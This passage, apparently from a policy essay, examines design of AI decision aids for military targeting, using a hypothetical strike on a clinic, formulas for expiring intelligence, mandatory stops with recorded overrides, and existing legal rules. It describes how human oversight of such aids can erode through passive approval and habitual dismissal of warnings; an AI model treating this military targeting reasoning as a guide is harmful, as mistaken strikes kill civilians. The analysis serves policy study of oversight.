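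The officer asks for two more nights of video. On both nights, the same 14 men leave the building with mortar tubes, fire from a field outside the town and return. Headquarters warns the clinic on 12 June and gives it 24 hours to remove the men, but they come back. The next table shows how the record changes.

| Legal question | What would settle the doubt | Output on 10 June | Output on 14 June | Remaining doubt, and who accepted it |
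|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Video of who sleeps there and what they carry | Unresolved | Supported by two nights of video | Whether all 14 sleep there; the intelligence officer |
| Loss of protection | Signs that fighters operate from the building | Unresolved | Supported by the same video | None recorded |
| Warning | A search of other units' files, or a new warning | Stop | Given on 12 June and ignored | None recorded |
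| Military advantage | A count of the fighters | No answer | Loss of a mortar crew | How soon the group could replace it; the brigade commander |
| Civilian harm | A night count, and a legal ruling on wounded fighters | No answer | Two to nine patients at night; rule still disputed | Legal adviser counts every patient; nobody has accepted the harm |
| Less harmful attack | Tracking the men when they leave | No answer | Yes, in the field | Whether the field will be empty; the brigade commander, if a drone checks first |

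By 14 June the evidence that fighters are misusing the clinic is strong, and an aid that calculated a verdict on the nominated building might well approve the strike. But the last row lists a better option, which is to attack the mortar crew in the field and spare the patients, so the commander rejects the strike on the clinic. The disputed rule doesn't affect an attack in the field, because no wounded fighters are there.

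On 10 June, the other aids would have displayed much less.

| Aid | Display on 10 June | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-only | Building, long crates, armed man, people arriving by day | An officer who remembers the barracks may read the crates and the man as confirmation |
| Verdict | "Prohibited" if the aid used the emblem, "permitted" if it used the old database entry | The user may not know which it used |
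| Protection search | Nomination halted: red crescent, and address on the list of clinics | It has nothing to report if the roof is bare and the list is old |
| Evidence record | Two questions unresolved, three without an answer, one stop | It takes the longest to prepare and read |

The protection search gets the right result with the least work, but only because the clinic is marked and listed. If it had been neither, the record would still have raised doubts about the building, because the evidence that it was a barracks was more than two years old. The two therefore work better together, with the search run on every nomination and the record used to guide the investigation that follows.

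### Expiry dates, mandatory stops and recorded overrides

The barracks entry should have lost its force before anyone relied on it. If a share *h* of similar facts changes in each period, as in the model used for Minab, an armed force that accepts a chance of at most *x* that a fact has changed can calculate the expiry date *t*:

*t* = ln(1 − *x*) / ln(1 − *h*).

With *x* at 1 per cent, if 2 per cent of buildings of a given type change use each year, a record of such a building's use expires after about six months. If 5 per cent change use each year, the record expires after about ten weeks. If a truck has a 20 per cent chance of changing its cargo each day, an observation of the cargo expires after about an hour. These rates of change are invented. Expired evidence should stay visible because it may explain why someone nominated the target, but it should no longer count as support.

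A mandatory stop blocks approval until someone takes a specified action. Stops should be rare, because people learn to dismiss frequent ones. Good reasons for a stop are a protected site with no warning on file, a target whose only evidence of military use has expired, and an unanswered report that a site has changed. The analyst's note about the Minab school could have triggered the last kind of stop if the two systems had been connected.

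Some stops need an override. For example, a unit under mortar fire from a clinic may have no time to warn the clinic before firing back. The person who overrides a stop should have to record the particular doubt and the reason for going ahead, and that record should stay attached to the target in every later system. Investigating overrides can also help a force check the rule that triggers the stops. If the stop was right in one of 50 overrides, the rule is probably too sensitive, but if it was right in 15, commanders are ignoring good warnings.

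Brian Hudson proposes a different kind of stop in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). After credible evidence of grave civilian harm involving a system, the armed forces would have to suspend its use in comparable missions, commission an independent review of the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed too often.

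The proposal doesn't define "grave" or "comparable", though its effect depends heavily on both terms. According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so a broad suspension after Minab would have affected nearly the whole campaign. A narrower suspension, covering only fixed targets with old database entries, would have been easier for commanders to accept and would have addressed the fault that apparently led to the Minab strike.

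### Workload, delay and ignored warnings

Long records could overwhelm the people who have to read them. If each record took 15 minutes to review, 1,000 nominations a day would need 250 hours of work, or about 32 people on eight-hour shifts. But a tank in an open field does not need the same record as a clinic. If 200 of the 1,000 nominations needed a full review, seven people could do those reviews. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of such systems within what their users can mentally handle, which also implies a limit on how many targets a force nominates.

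Reviews also slow decisions, and a lawful target may escape while somebody reads. This objection is strong for moving targets and for troops under attack, who had seconds to decide at Barisha. An aid for those situations could display a single line, such as the most important unchecked fact. The objection is much weaker for buildings, because a force can prepare their records weeks ahead. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who creates time pressure by choosing a faster method cannot use that pressure to excuse skipping precautions. British forces trialled a targeting system called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could cut the process from hours or days to minutes. A force could use some of the time saved for verification, but that time is no longer available if the force uses it to nominate more targets.

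Officers may also dismiss stops and doubts by habit, as clinicians do with drug alerts. Specific warnings should help. An officer can act on "No warning to the clinic on file" but not on "legal risk: medium". Recording overrides might add some pressure, since officers know that somebody may read their reasons later. But if senior commanders value speed above everything else, officers will enter a reason and continue. No display can prevent that, so somebody outside the chain of command has to review the overrides.

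### Weak evidence in legal language

A table with legal headings can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The call about "the old barracks" is one ambiguous remark, but it may seem more solid under the heading "military use" than it did in the analyst's notes. An analyst might also enter the crates under both military use and military advantage, so that one observation appears to support the attack twice. The record can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by linking each entry to the original recording or image and marking any item that appears more than once. The remaining risk is a reason to let lawyers and intelligence analysts test the headings before commanders see them.

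A record can still give false precision without an overall score. "10 to 45 people" looks like a measurement, although somebody may have guessed both ends. "Last checked 8 June" is misleading if an analyst only opened the file that day. "Checked" should therefore mean that someone made a new observation, and every range should come with the method used to produce it. Where there is no sound basis for a number, as with the clinic at night, the record should leave it out.

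### Who gets the blame

A detailed record might protect the organisation by shifting blame to one officer. If the clinic file lists a doubt and a captain approves the attack, investigators can point to the captain's name and ignore whoever supplied a bad database entry or demanded 1,000 targets a day. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands" problem, in which a system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people, from its designers to its users. Users can also blame the machine, and Galliott and Scholz's follow-up lists this transfer of responsibility as a possible consequence of their own design.

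The remedy is for the file to record, besides the final signature, who wrote the barracks entry, who set its expiry date, who dismissed a warning and who set the deadline. Even then, people may avoid writing down doubts that could later incriminate them. An armed force could protect staff who report a doubt in good faith and punish those who delete one, but it is uncertain whether staff would trust that protection.

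### The case for keeping "lawful" off the screen

An aid that displays "lawful" reduces several facts and a reading of the law to one word, so a commander cannot tell whether the word reflects good evidence, a generous interpretation or a missing entry. Human Rights Watch stresses that users may be unable to see when an aid's inferences are unreliable. The word also sounds like permission, and verbal labels convey recommendations more strongly than numbers do. An officer who later has to justify a strike could point to the screen instead of the evidence.

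There are reasonable arguments for displaying a legal verdict. Software that labels somebody an operative already relies on a legal assumption, and an open verdict is easier to challenge than a hidden one. But the evidence record can expose such assumptions without stating a conclusion. A clear "unlawful" might also help a junior officer far from a lawyer, but a stop can protect the clinic without the aid ever declaring other targets lawful. This design deliberately lets the aid stop a strike but not approve one, because a mistaken approval can kill people, while a mistaken stop usually causes a delay.

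Banning one word would achieve little if the aid could show a green border or the label "valid target" instead, so the ban has to cover every signal that users would read as legal clearance. It need not cover human conclusions. Once a commander and a legal adviser have decided, the file should include their judgment and reasons under their names.

### What current rules require of outputs

No international rule in force specifies what a targeting aid must display. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I comes closest, requiring states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Whether it covers decision aids is disputed. The ICRC argues that states should review any aid that affects how forces use weapons. In a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean research school, Mei Ching Liu notes the difficulty that the same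 software might find targets one day and missing persons the next. Liu would broaden Article 36 to include aids that forces could use for targeting. Israel is not bound by the article and has reviewed weapons voluntarily, but it is unclear whether it reviewed its targeting aids before using them in Gaza.

A review could still usefully check whether an aid hides the age of its evidence or lets users dismiss a protected site with one click. Afina argues that reviews of machine learning systems have to be repeated as the systems change, which matters for an aid that developers retrain during a war.

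American policy has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 concerns autonomy in weapons, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for traceable and reliable systems but don't specify what a target file should contain. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train users to understand an AI system's limits and to reduce automation bias. Hudson reports that the House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack.

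Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI comes closer to regulating outputs. It requires the relevant people to understand what a system produces, and designers to build in the means of doing so. An evidence record would be one way to do this, but the policy does not require one. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how the Ministry of Defence should put the policy's principles into practice.

Texts from the United Nations and from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, are more general still. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises states' submitted views and sets no standard. According to HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, the red lines in a report by REAIM's Global Commission would bar AI from selecting and engaging targets by itself and keep it out of nuclear decisions. An aid whose user approves every nomination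 would not cross either line, however little the user knew. Human Rights Watch criticises the summit texts as abstract. At UN talks in June 2026, it called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards, including a requirement that systems be explainable and traceable.

International efforts to write new rules have concentrated on autonomous weapons. According to a 2025 submission to the United Nations, published by the Asser Institute, the UN expert group in Geneva has dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross renewed their appeal for rules on autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). Such rules would probably not cover decision aids, because an aid does not apply force itself. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* reports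 that legal scholars have called for regulation of these aids, which they consider largely unregulated.

Blanchard and Bruun write that governments can add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They also warn that an aid can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. If new rules defined autonomy by how people use a system, the rules could cover an aid whose users approve each target within seconds.
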